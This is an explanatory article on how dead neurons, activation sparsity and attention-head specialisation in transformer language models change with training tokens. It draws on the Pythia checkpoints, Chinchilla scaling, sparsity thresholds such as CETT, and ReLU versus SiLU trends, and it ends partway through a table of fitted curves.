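# How dead neurons, activation sparsity and attention-head specialisation change with training tokens

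## Neurons, attention heads and training budgets

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all of its computation takes place in attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and in the neurons of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at a single position. Many of these units have little visible effect. Some neurons, called dead neurons, never fire on ordinary text. Others fire on few tokens, so a typical token activates only a fraction of each layer, which is called activation sparsity. Some heads are idle, while others specialise in narrow functions such as attending to the previous word. These proportions change during training, so a count of dead neurons or idle heads depends on when it is taken as well as on the model.

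### The transformer block

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Every token enters the stack as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Because of this addition, the model's scores for the next token can be split into separate contributions from its heads and MLP layers, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). A researcher can therefore test whether a given unit does anything by deleting its term from the sum and seeing what changes.

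An attention head first scores every position up to the current one, then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the scores:

weight on position j = softmax of (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d

head output = sum over j of (weight on j) × x_j W_V W_O

Here x_i is the vector at the current position, x_j the vector at the same or an earlier position, and d the length of the head's internal vectors. The four W matrices are learned. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where the head takes information from. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies and in what form that reaches the residual stream. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. An idle head typically puts most of its weight on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) from which it copies very little.

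An MLP neuron looks at one position only. It multiplies the vector x by its input weights, puts the resulting number through an activation function g, and uses the outcome to scale a fixed output vector:

neuron output = g(x · w_in) × w_out

The layer's output is the sum over all its neurons. One can think of w_in as a pattern and w_out as what the neuron adds to the residual stream when that pattern appears. The activation function is also the reason for studying neurons one at a time. Without it, one could rotate the layer's hidden coordinates and undo the rotation in the output weights without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate would be special. Applying a function to each coordinate separately breaks that symmetry. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neurons are therefore more likely to be individually meaningful, which is a much weaker claim than that each neuron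 has one meaning.

### Exact zeros and near zeros

How easy it is to tell a silent neuron from a working one depends on the activation function g. ReLU, the older choice, returns its input if that is positive and exactly zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron with a negative input adds nothing to the residual stream. SiLU, common in current models, multiplies the input z by the sigmoid of z, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. An input of −1 gives about −0.27, and an input of −5 gives about −0.03. The output gets closer to zero as the input falls further, but it is exactly zero only at z = 0.

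*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) places SiLU, GELU and ReLU in one family of functions, z × sigmoid(βz). Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, and the curve approaches ReLU as β grows. The paper also reports the share of exact zeros among the values entering the MLP's output matrix in finished models of about 7 billion parameters. The share was 97% in OPT 6.7B, which uses ReLU, 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. Switching Llama 7B to ReLU and training it on another 30 billion tokens raised its share to 62%. A good part of any sparsity figure therefore comes from the choice of activation function rather than from learning.

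Not every neuron in a SiLU model matters for every token. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) discarded the weakest neuron outputs in LLaMA models and found hardly any effect on performance until the discarded share passed about 70%. Such a model is sparse in effect, but researchers have to choose the threshold below which an output counts as zero.

Most recent models complicate the neuron further by adding a gate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLP layers in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

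neuron output = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in) × w_out

The layer is called SwiGLU when g is SiLU and ReGLU when g is ReLU. The gated versions predicted missing text better than the plain ones with the same amount of computation. Shazeer had no explanation for this and attributed it to "divine benevolence". The gate value alone does not determine how much a gated neuron contributes, because the other factor can also be small. But with a ReLU gate, a negative gate input sets the neuron's output to zero. A gated neuron needs three weight vectors where a plain one needs two, so Shazeer cut the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of parameters the same. Raw neuron counts in the two designs are therefore not comparable.

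### Token budgets and the 20-to-1 rule

At each of many training steps, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, or loss. The token budget is the number of tokens used up to a given point, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at that point. Dividing the token budget by the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable numbers, gives tokens per parameter, the usual measure of how long a model has trained relative to its size.

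The reference value for that yardstick comes from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to spend a fixed amount of computing, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A bigger model leaves fewer tokens to train it on, and the other way round. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss as

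L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, E the loss that no model could get below, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data. This fit and two other methods all pointed to growing model and data in about equal proportion. For a model of 1 billion parameters the best budget came out at 20.2 billion tokens, for 10 billion parameters at 205 billion. They then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute on 300 billion tokens. By this standard most large models of the day were undertrained. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, had fewer than 2 tokens per parameter.

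The ratio stays near 20 across sizes only because the two exponents α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when the exponents match, the amount of compute drops out of the formula for the best ratio. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cautions that the figure of 20 came from one model family with its own optimiser, tokeniser and data, and that another family may have a different optimum. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) did find about 20 to be close to optimal on the Pile, a public collection of English text. On its curve for the Chinchilla results, a ratio of 5 or 80 raises the loss by only about 1% at equal compute.

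So "compute-optimal" describes a good way to spend a training budget, and nothing in particular happens inside a network as it passes 20 tokens per parameter. An overtrained model, meaning one trained well past that optimum, generally keeps improving. Developers overtrain on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with the example of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such ratios are no longer unusual. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked the reports of 257 base models. Among dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token), they found a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. According to Epoch AI's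 *Open-weight models* page, the ratio grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to 2025 for models with downloadable weights.

### The Pythia suite

Much of what is known about how units change over training comes from models with published checkpoints, and the most widely used of these is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It includes models of eight sizes, all trained on the same text from the Pile in the same order, and a second set of eight trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or just under 300 billion tokens in total. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000.

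All model sizes have the same token budget, so smaller models get more tokens per parameter. The ratios below are that budget divided by the exact parameter counts on EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card.

| Model | Attention heads | Tokens per parameter at the end | Step at which the ratio passes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 4,260 | 670 |
| 160M | 144 | 1,850 | 1,550 |
| 410M | 384 | 740 | 3,900 |
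| 1B | 128 | 296 | 9,600 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 212 | 13,500 |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 108 | 26,500 |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 44 | 65,400 |
| 12B | 1,440 | 25 | 113,000 |

The 160M model passes the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters after about 1% of its training, and the 12B model passes it after almost 80%. Being small is therefore different from being undertrained. The finished 160M model is heavily overtrained, while the finished 12B model, which is 73 times larger, is just above the compute-optimal ratio and far below the ratio now typical for its size. Researchers can study a small model at any lower ratio by choosing an earlier checkpoint. At step 128, Pythia 160M had about 1.7 tokens per parameter, the same as GPT-3 at the end of its training.

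This makes comparisons between the finished Pythia models hard to interpret, because tokens per parameter fall as model size rises. If the 12B model had more dead neurons than the 160M model, the cause might be its size or its fewer training tokens per parameter, and the final checkpoints could not separate the two. Earlier checkpoints help because one can compare the models at the same ratio, say 20 tokens per parameter, but the models will then have trained on different numbers of tokens. At step 10,000, both models had processed the same 21 billion tokens, which is 129 per parameter for the smaller and 1.8 for the larger.

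The ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on which parameters are counted. Nearly half of the parameters in Pythia 160M belong to the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these out when measuring model size for most analyses. Doing so gives the 160M model a final ratio of about 3,500, while the 12B model's ratio rises only from 25 to 26.

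An early checkpoint of a long training run also differs from a model trained on a short schedule. The learning rate, which sets how large each weight update is, normally falls over a run. In Pythia it falls to a tenth of its peak by step 143,000, but at step 2,000 it has barely begun to fall. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a model whose schedule fits the shorter budget. This finding doesn't establish whether dead neurons or idle heads also differ, but a "low-budget" measurement of either may depend on whether it comes from an early checkpoint or a completed short run.

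Random variation between runs is easier to account for, at least for small models. PolyPythias, a later extension of Pythia, retrains five model sizes from 14M to 410M with nine more random seeds each. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* model card, some extra 160M runs vary only the starting weights and others only the order of the data. Researchers can use these runs to check whether a change in, for example, the share of dead neurons is larger than the ordinary difference between runs.

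### From a low budget to a high one

Suppose a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has a tenth of its neurons dead, a third of its attention heads idle, or most of its neurons polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things). Would the same be true if it were trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter?

How neurons and attention heads change during training matters in practice to interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a model does from its internal parts. They often study small or briefly trained models, which take less compute to train and probe, and hope the findings carry over to models in general use. If many neurons that respond to one thing early in training later respond to several, a method of labelling neurons could pass its tests on an early checkpoint and do badly on the finished model. If idle heads become useful later, an early map of which heads matter will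 be out of date.

Measurements taken early in training may not hold later. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the activation ratio, the average share of neurons contributing to the output for a given token, falls with more training data in ReLU models and rises in SiLU models. An early measurement would therefore overestimate the later ratio in ReLU models and underestimate it in SiLU models. Early measurements can also miss properties that appear later. In Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training.

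The share of heads doing a job can stay stable while the individual heads change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked the heads that continue repeated sequences in three models in the 1-billion-parameter class, including Pythia 1B. Of all the heads that did this either when the ability first formed or at the end of training, only about a third did it at both points. Anyone explaining particular heads, rather than counting them, therefore needs to know whether the same heads are still doing the job.

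## Deciding when a neuron counts as silent

The number of neurons counted as silent depends on how small an output must be to count as zero and how much text the neuron must stay silent on. Published studies differ on both criteria, so two papers could report 10% and 40% dead neurons for the same model. Counts from early and late checkpoints are comparable only if both criteria stay fixed.

### Activity per token, per sequence and per batch

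Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured the share of a layer's neurons that fire, meaning they have a non-zero output, over three spans of text. Per-token use is the share that fire on a single token, averaged over tokens, which is the activation ratio with a threshold of exactly zero. Per-sequence use is the share that fire at least once in a sequence (512 tokens in their experiments). Per-batch use is the share that fire at least once in a batch of 16 sequences, or 8,192 tokens.

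A hypothetical layer of eight neurons shows how much these measures can differ. The batch has two sequences of four tokens each, and the table lists the neurons that fire on each token.

| Position | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 5, 7 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 6, 8 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 |

Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and each token activates two of them, each sequence activates four, and the batch as a whole activates all eight. Use is then 25% per token, 50% per sequence and 100% per batch. In a second layer of the same size, the same two neurons fire on every token and the other six never fire. Its use is 25% on all three measures, and six of its neurons look dead.

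The activation ratio is 25% for both layers because it is the average of the neurons' firing frequencies. In the first layer, all eight neurons fire a quarter of the time, while in the second, two always fire and six never do. The ratio does limit how many neurons can be dead, since a layer with an activation ratio of 25% can have at most 75% of its neurons dead.

Wild and Anderson found the same divergence in a six-layer ReLU model with 32,768 neurons per layer. The last layer was sparser than the first when measured per token (3.0% of neurons used, against 4.1%) but much less sparse when measured per batch (95.6%, against 13.3%).

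Per-token figures also depend on each token's position in its sequence. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained ReLU models with a penalty on large activations. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first few tokens of a sequence activated far more neurons than later ones. A sample cut into short sequences would therefore give a higher activation ratio than the same text cut into long sequences.

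### Thresholds for a single token

The simplest rule counts a neuron as inactive if its activation is exactly zero. This works only for ReLU and similar functions that output exact zeros, and even then it treats a neuron with a tiny positive output the same as one that dominates the layer.

A fixed cut-off treats a neuron as inactive if the absolute value of its activation is below some number ε, which is the same in every layer. The absolute value matters because SiLU gives negative outputs that are too large to ignore. A single ε is hard to choose because typical sizes differ between layers. *ReLU² Wins* found that the average size of a neuron's output in LLaMA-2 7B grows with depth, so a cut-off on output size that suited the late layers would discard too much in the early ones.

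Top-k avoids that problem by keeping the k largest activations in each layer on every token. This fixes the activation ratio at k divided by the number of neurons, so the method can show how much a model's performance drops at a given sparsity, but not how sparse the model is on its own.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, used a more flexible rule called top-p. It keeps the largest values until their absolute sizes add up to a share p of the total, so the number kept can vary from token to token. They defined a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it retained at least 99% of its accuracy. For Gemma3-27B, this was 53% when they applied the rule to the gate values and 74% when they applied it to the product of the gate and the neuron's other factor. A sparsity figure for a gated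 model therefore means little unless readers know which quantity was measured.

It may be better to measure the neuron's whole output instead, since the length of the output vector w_out also affects how much reaches the residual stream. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) tested both measures by masking the lowest-ranked neurons. Performance hardly declined when 70% of neurons were masked by activation value, or when 80% were masked by output size. Output size therefore appears to better identify the neurons that matter least.

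### CETT and the 1% search

CETT, short for cumulative errors of tail truncation, starts from these output sizes. *ReLU² Wins* introduced it to measure how much a layer's output changes when one skips its smallest contributions:

CETT(x) = ‖ sum of n_i(x) over i in D ‖ / ‖ MLP(x) ‖, where D = { i : ‖n_i(x)‖ < ε }

Here n_i(x) is the output vector of neuron i for input x, MLP(x) is the layer's full output, and double bars denote the length of a vector. D is the set of neurons with outputs shorter than the threshold ε. The numerator is the length of the sum of the skipped vectors, so contributions in opposite directions can cancel. A CETT of 0.2 means the error is a fifth as long as the layer's full output.

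Suppose the eight neurons in a layer have outputs of length 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, all at right angles. By Pythagoras, the full output has length 11.5. Skipping the five shortest outputs gives an error of length 1.7, which is a CETT of 0.14. Also skipping the output of length 2 raises the CETT to 0.23. With a limit of 0.2, three neurons therefore count as active, and the activation ratio is 37.5%. If only neurons with an output of exactly zero counted as silent, the ratio would be 100%, because none of these outputs is zero.

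In practice, researchers fix the permitted error and search for the threshold ε in each layer that produces it. Every layer then has the same relative error but its own ε, which accounts for differences in scale between layers. *ReLU² Wins* recommended an error of 0.2 because 1.3-billion-parameter models with four different activation functions all began to lose performance at about that level. In LLaMA-2 7B, the same error corresponded to skipping about 70% of neurons.

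Luo and colleagues replaced the recommended value with a search based on the model's predictions. Their measure, CETT-PPL-1%, uses perplexity (PPL), which is the exponential of the average loss and rises as predictions get worse. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a range of possible CETT values from 0 to 1 and try the midpoint.
2. Find the threshold in each layer that gives this error, and run the model on validation text while skipping every output below its layer's threshold.
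3. Divide the resulting perplexity by that of the full model. If the ratio is below 1.01, continue with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is very narrow, then record the share of neurons still active.

Halving the range works because perplexity rises steadily with CETT. A 1% rise in perplexity is an increase in loss of about 0.01.

Allowing a 1% rise in perplexity is a compromise, which Luo and colleagues tested on ten models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Average reading comprehension scores fell by 0.3 percentage points at a 1% rise, 2.2 points at 5% and 3.6 points at 10%. Commonsense reasoning scores barely changed at any of these settings, so a researcher who tested only those tasks could have justified a much looser threshold and reported much sparser models.

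On the ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, CETT-PPL-1% gave an activation ratio 61% lower than counting zeros did. This reduction is relative, so if counting zeros gave 20%, CETT-PPL-1% would give about 8%. More than half of the neurons with nonzero outputs contributed so little that removing them together had almost no effect on predictions.

Luo and colleagues found that sparsity readings fluctuated considerably early in training, so they ran the search on the last five pretraining checkpoints together and applied the resulting CETT value to all earlier ones. This keeps the permitted error constant across checkpoints, but an early checkpoint's perplexity may rise by more or less than 1% at that value.

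### Rare neurons and the size of the sample

A threshold settles whether a neuron is active on a given token. Whether it is dead is a question about all the text the model might ever receive, and researchers can only test a sample. If a neuron fires with probability p on each token, independently of the others, the chance that it stays silent for n tokens and so looks dead is

(1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small

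The table gives this chance for three sample sizes in use.

| Neuron fires on one token in | 8,192 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 1 million | 99% | 35% | under 0.001% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 90% | 14% |

A neuron that fires once in a million tokens will almost certainly look dead in a batch of 8,192 tokens, and has about a one-in-three chance of looking dead after a million. Yet it would fire about 300,000 times in a training run as long as Pythia's. If a neuron is silent over n tokens, its firing rate is unlikely to be above about 3/n, at the usual 95% level. That limit is one token in 2,700 after 8,192 tokens of silence, and one in 6.7 million after 20 million.

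A rising count of dead neurons during training can be a sign of specialisation, and only a larger sample would distinguish this from neurons actually dying. If every neuron in a layer fires on one token in 1,000 early in training and one in 100,000 later, a test on 8,192 tokens would find practically no dead neurons at the first checkpoint and 92% at the second, although every neuron still works.

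The formula also assumes that firings are spread evenly through the text, but a word that appears once in a document tends to appear again. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons in OPT models that fire only on variants of one word, such as "weather" or "school". Suppose such a word occurs ten times in one document out of 1,000, and each document has 1,000 tokens. The neuron then fires on one token in 100,000. If the firings were independent, it would have a 0.003% chance of staying silent for 1.05 million tokens. But those tokens come from only 1,050 documents, and there is a 35% chance that none of them contains the word. For a neuron like this, the number of documents in the sample matters more than the number of tokens.

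Mirzadeh and colleagues found that neuron use overlaps strongly between nearby tokens. In OPT 6.7B, about half of all neurons had not fired after the first 150 tokens of a text. If every neuron had fired independently on 3% of tokens, the model's average, only about 1% would have been unused by then. Burstiness is one reason for the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from bursts. Many neurons would remain unused even without clustering if some fired often and others hardly ever.

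Taking short extracts from many documents would reduce the problem with bursts, but it can make some working neurons look dead. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire only at certain positions in a sequence, whatever the text. The OPT models accept up to 2,048 tokens, and a neuron that fires only near the end of that range would never fire in 512-token extracts, however many were sampled.

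### Definitions of a dead neuron

Some definitions do not require complete silence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which trained small models as a testbed for interpretability, set a minimum firing frequency. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) judged a neuron by whether it still takes part in learning.

| Source | Test for a dead neuron | Text or period |
|---|---|---|
| Wild and Anderson | Never fires in a batch | 8,192 tokens |
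| Cetin and colleagues | Never fires during one training step | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Voita and colleagues | Never fires on a large, varied collection | Over 20 million tokens |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Fires on fewer than 5 tokens in a million | Check every 1,000 training steps |
| Dewulf and colleagues | Persistently receives small gradients and small updates | Across training |

Voita and colleagues used the strictest test of silence, on a collection that included Wikipedia, mathematics problems, code, court opinions and medical abstracts, but they pointed out that some of the silent neurons might respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in it. The frequency rule in *Sparse Transformer* is looser and catches neurons that do fire. Each training step had 16,384 tokens, so a neuron at the limit would fire about 80 times between checks. Neurons below the limit got new random weights, so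 the rule is as much a way to reuse capacity as a test for dead neurons.

Cetin and colleagues applied their test separately to every training step, so a neuron could count as dead at one step and alive at the next. Wild and Anderson found that 12% of the neurons in the last layer of their model were silent in the first batch but active by the end. They concluded that silence in one batch proves little at the start of training.

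Silence in a single batch meant more later in training. At step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson took the neurons that were silent in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and forced them to zero for the rest of the run. The model's accuracy did not differ statistically from that of a run without this intervention, whereas removing the same share of neurons at random made performance collapse. So a batch of 8,192 tokens, though far too small to prove that a neuron never fires, was enough to find neurons that the model could do without. However, a neuron that matters on one token in a million could be removed without noticeably changing average accuracy.

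Dewulf and colleagues needed a different kind of definition because most of their models used SwiGLU, where a neuron's output is almost never exactly zero. Their definition requires a neuron's weight updates and its gradient, the signal from which the optimiser computes those updates, to both stay low across training, because a neuron may get little of either for a while and still contribute to the output.

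They couldn't observe the training of finished models, so they devised a substitute test for these. They froze the weights, accumulated gradients over 1,000 steps, and called a neuron dead if it met two conditions. Its leverage score, a measure of the neuron's share in the update, had to be below 1% of the average for both sets of input weights. Its typical activation also had to be below 5% of the median for its layer. The second condition is there because a neuron that has already learned a stable feature may also receive little gradient. In the later layers of Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters, they found neurons with low leverage but large activations. They chose the cut-offs to match the dead neurons in their own training runs and described the results for other models as preliminary.

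These definitions can disagree about the same neuron. A ReLU neuron that never fires gets no gradient from the loss, so it would normally count as dead under both. But a neuron can also fire on every token and learn almost nothing, and no test for silence would detect it.

### Code and prose

The kind of text affects some of these measurements much more than others. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were sparser on highly formatted data, such as code and multiple-choice questions, and warn that CETT-PPL-1% can give different results for the same model on different data. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that critical sparsity varied widely between tasks. One possible reason is that some text is more predictable. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Cetin and colleagues, the tokens that activated the fewest neurons included pieces of web addresses and of contractions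 such as "doesn't", which make the next token easy to predict. Names of places and substances activated the most. Code has many predictable tokens, so it may well activate fewer neurons on average.

Dead neurons, by contrast, hardly changed with the text in the one careful comparison. Dewulf and colleagues tested Rnj-1 on two collections of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. They found between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons out of 524,288, and over 99% of them were the same neurons each time. This is evidence against the idea that these neurons activate only on code or equations. However, it covers only one model and one definition, and a count based on silence in a small sample would be more likely to miss a whole subject area.

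*R-Sparse* (2025) also reported very similar patterns of importance on text from GitHub, ArXiv, StackExchange and Wikipedia. Its method ranks input channels and components of the weight matrices rather than neurons, so the result is only indirect evidence about neuron counts.

Sparsity can also vary little between batches. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the finished Nemotron-H 8B, which uses squared ReLU as its activation function, on 256 evaluation batches. Average sparsity was 92.7%, and the least sparse batch had 91.8%. The corresponding activation ratios are 7.3% and 8.2%, a relative difference of 13%. In a model this sparse, the effect of a change in evaluation text could be mistaken for a modest effect of training unless every checkpoint is measured on the same tokens.

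## How the share of firing neurons changes with training data

Before training, the random weights of a ReLU layer give its neurons positive and negative inputs about equally often, so about half of them fire on any token. After training, often fewer than a tenth do. Most of this drop happens early in training. After that, as the model trains on more text, the share of firing neurons slowly keeps falling with ReLU but slowly rises with SiLU.

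### Why ReLU layers become sparse

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured the share of neurons with a nonzero output in T5-Base, a text model with 24 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. The share fell from about 50% at initialisation to an average of 2.7% at the end of training, with 1.1% in the sparsest layer and 12.0% in the densest. The training objective did not reward inactivity. The remaining activity was not limited to a few neurons. In the first layer, 93.5% of neurons fired on less than a tenth of tokens, but every neuron fired at least once in the sample of 409,600 tokens.

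To find a cause, Li and colleagues looked at the gradient before the first update. They considered a network that ends in a ReLU layer followed by a linear output layer. If p_j is the input to neuron j and v_j its output vector, the network's output f is the sum of ReLU(p_j) v_j over all neurons. With a target y and the squared-error loss L = ½‖f − y‖², the gradient for an active neuron i is

∂L/∂p_i = v_i · (f − y) = p_i ‖v_i‖² + (sum over other neurons j of ReLU(p_j) v_i · v_j) − v_i · y

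At initialisation the output vectors are centred on zero and independent of each other and of the target, so the second and third terms average to zero over the random choice of vectors. This leaves an average gradient of p_i times the average of ‖v_i‖², which is positive. Raising p_i would therefore raise the loss, so the optimiser lowers it. An untrained neuron adds noise to the prediction, and turning the neuron down reduces that noise. Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

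The proof covers very little of a real training run. It requires output vectors that are independent of the target, and Li and colleagues point out that the first update ends that independence. It also applies only to the last MLP layer, although every layer of T5 became sparse. The optimiser also can't change p_i directly. It changes weights that all tokens share, so lowering a neuron's input on one token may raise it on another. In the squared-error case, the average push is proportional to p_i, so it weakens as the input approaches zero. That explains why activations shrink at first, but not why so many end up at exactly zero.

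The other half of the case is a set of experiments against explanations from the data. Perhaps meaningful labels sort the data into compact groups, or natural data has a simple structure that a few neurons can capture, or the model is so large that it can memorise its training set with neurons to spare. Li and colleagues tested each idea on a vision transformer, which classifies images, by removing the supposed cause:

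- **Random labels.** They replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels with random ones. Layers became sparser as the share rose to 70%. At 100%, the early layers became sparser still and the later ones denser, but every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.
- **Random images.** They replaced every image with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, again with fewer than 10% active everywhere.
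- **Endless random data.** They generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so the model never met the same pair twice and could not memorise them. The first four layers became sparser, while the middle layers had close to 10% to 20% of their neurons active.

All of these figures are far below the initial 50%, so a network can become sparse even with nothing meaningful to learn. The data still affects how sparse the network gets, most clearly in the middle layers of the third experiment. Li and colleagues therefore presented training dynamics as only a likely cause. All three experiments used images, so they don't show how much the structure of language contributes to sparsity in a text model.

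Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, offered an account that covers all layers and all training steps. It starts from the gradient on a neuron's input weights. For a single token with input vector x, this gradient is zero if the neuron is inactive and x × ∂L/∂a_i if it is active, where a_i is the neuron's activation. Adding up the squared lengths over a layer and rearranging gives

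number of active neurons = (total squared gradient on the input weights) / (average of ‖x‖² (∂L/∂a_i)² over active neurons)

Averaged over the training set, the numerator measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Training with noisy gradients tends to lead networks into flat regions, where the loss curves little, and Peng and colleagues connect sparsity to this tendency. For sequences of several tokens, the equation holds for an imaginary copy of the network in which each token has its own MLP weights.

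The equation is true whatever happens in training, so only measurements can show why the number of active neurons falls. In a ReLU vision transformer trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, the numerator rose, but the denominator rose faster. By this measure, the loss surface got sharper as the activations got sparser, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flatness causes sparsity. The number of active neurons fell because the denominator grew, through larger inputs to the layer, a stronger effect of each active neuron on the loss, or both. Late in the ImageNet-1K run, further training made the layers denser again. Peng and colleagues suspect that the scaling factors in the normalisation layers had shrunk and made the MLP inputs smaller.

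### The early drop and the plateau

In language models, the share of firing neurons stops falling early in training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training*, trained three models of about 100 million parameters on the Pile: a GPT, which predicts the next token, and a BERT and a T5, which fill in missing text. Every 4,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint and measured the share of neuron outputs that were exactly zero. In all three models this share rose from about 50% to about 90% within 20,000 steps, then fluctuated around 90% until the measurements ended at step 150,000.

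Which neurons fire together took longer to settle. Zhang and colleagues grouped the neurons in each checkpoint that tend to be active at the same time, then compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For consecutive checkpoints, the index started low and reached about 0.9 only after 50,000 steps. Even after that, checkpoints far apart in training remained dissimilar, because small changes added up over the 25 intervals between steps 50,000 and 150,000. Much of a map of these groups made at step 50,000 would therefore have been wrong by the end, even though the activation ratio was already steady when it was made.

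Sparsity may still change slightly during the plateau. A slow rise from 90% to 93% would be easy to miss among the fluctuations, but it would mean that 30% fewer neurons are active on each token.

### Opposite trends for ReLU and SiLU

Luo and colleagues found a change of about this size by measuring the activation ratio with CETT-PPL-1%. They trained models with 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, each in a ReLU and a SiLU version. All had gated MLP layers and the same training mixture of web text, code and other sources. They checked the results with a larger ReLU model, which had 2.4 billion parameters and nearly 800 billion training tokens.

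Luo and colleagues' learning-rate schedule makes their checkpoints easier to compare than Pythia's. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stays constant until a separate final stage, when it decays and instruction data is added to the training mixture. They focused on models before this stage, so the early and late checkpoints differ in training tokens but not in learning rate. However, the curves don't show how the activation ratio changes when the learning rate decays, as it does in almost every released model.

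With D as the number of training tokens in billions, the curves that fit best were

ReLU: A(D) = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

A₀ is the limit the activation ratio approaches with unlimited data, and α, b and c are constants fitted separately for each model. Because c and α are positive, the ReLU curve falls and the SiLU curve rises towards its limit. The last two columns of the table give the formulas' values at 10 and 100 billion tokens.

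| Model | α | b | c | A₀ | A at 10 billion | A at 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU 0.1B | 0.101 | −0.0151 | 3.20 | 0.0614 | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| ReLU 0.2B | 0.449 | −3.05 | 0.286 | 0.0674 | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| ReLU 0.4B | 0.683 | −3.46 | 0.0790 | 0.0690 | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| ReLU 0.8B | 1.01 | −3.49 | 0.00797 | 0.0721 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| ReLU 1.2B | 1.33 | −3.89 | 0.000903 | 0.0782 | 9.8% | 9.2% |
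| ReLU 2.4B | 1.53 | −3.46 | 0.000156 | 0.0648 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| SiLU 0.1B | 0.479 | – | 0.102 | 0.409 | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| SiLU 0.2B | 0.844 | – | 0.208 | 0.390 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| SiLU 0.4B | 1.03 | – | 0.420 | 0.385 | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| SiLU 0.8B | 0.995 | – | 0.562 | 0.383 | 32.6% | 37.7% |
| SiLU 1.2B | 0.967 | – | 0.538 | 0.382 | 32.4% | 37.6% |

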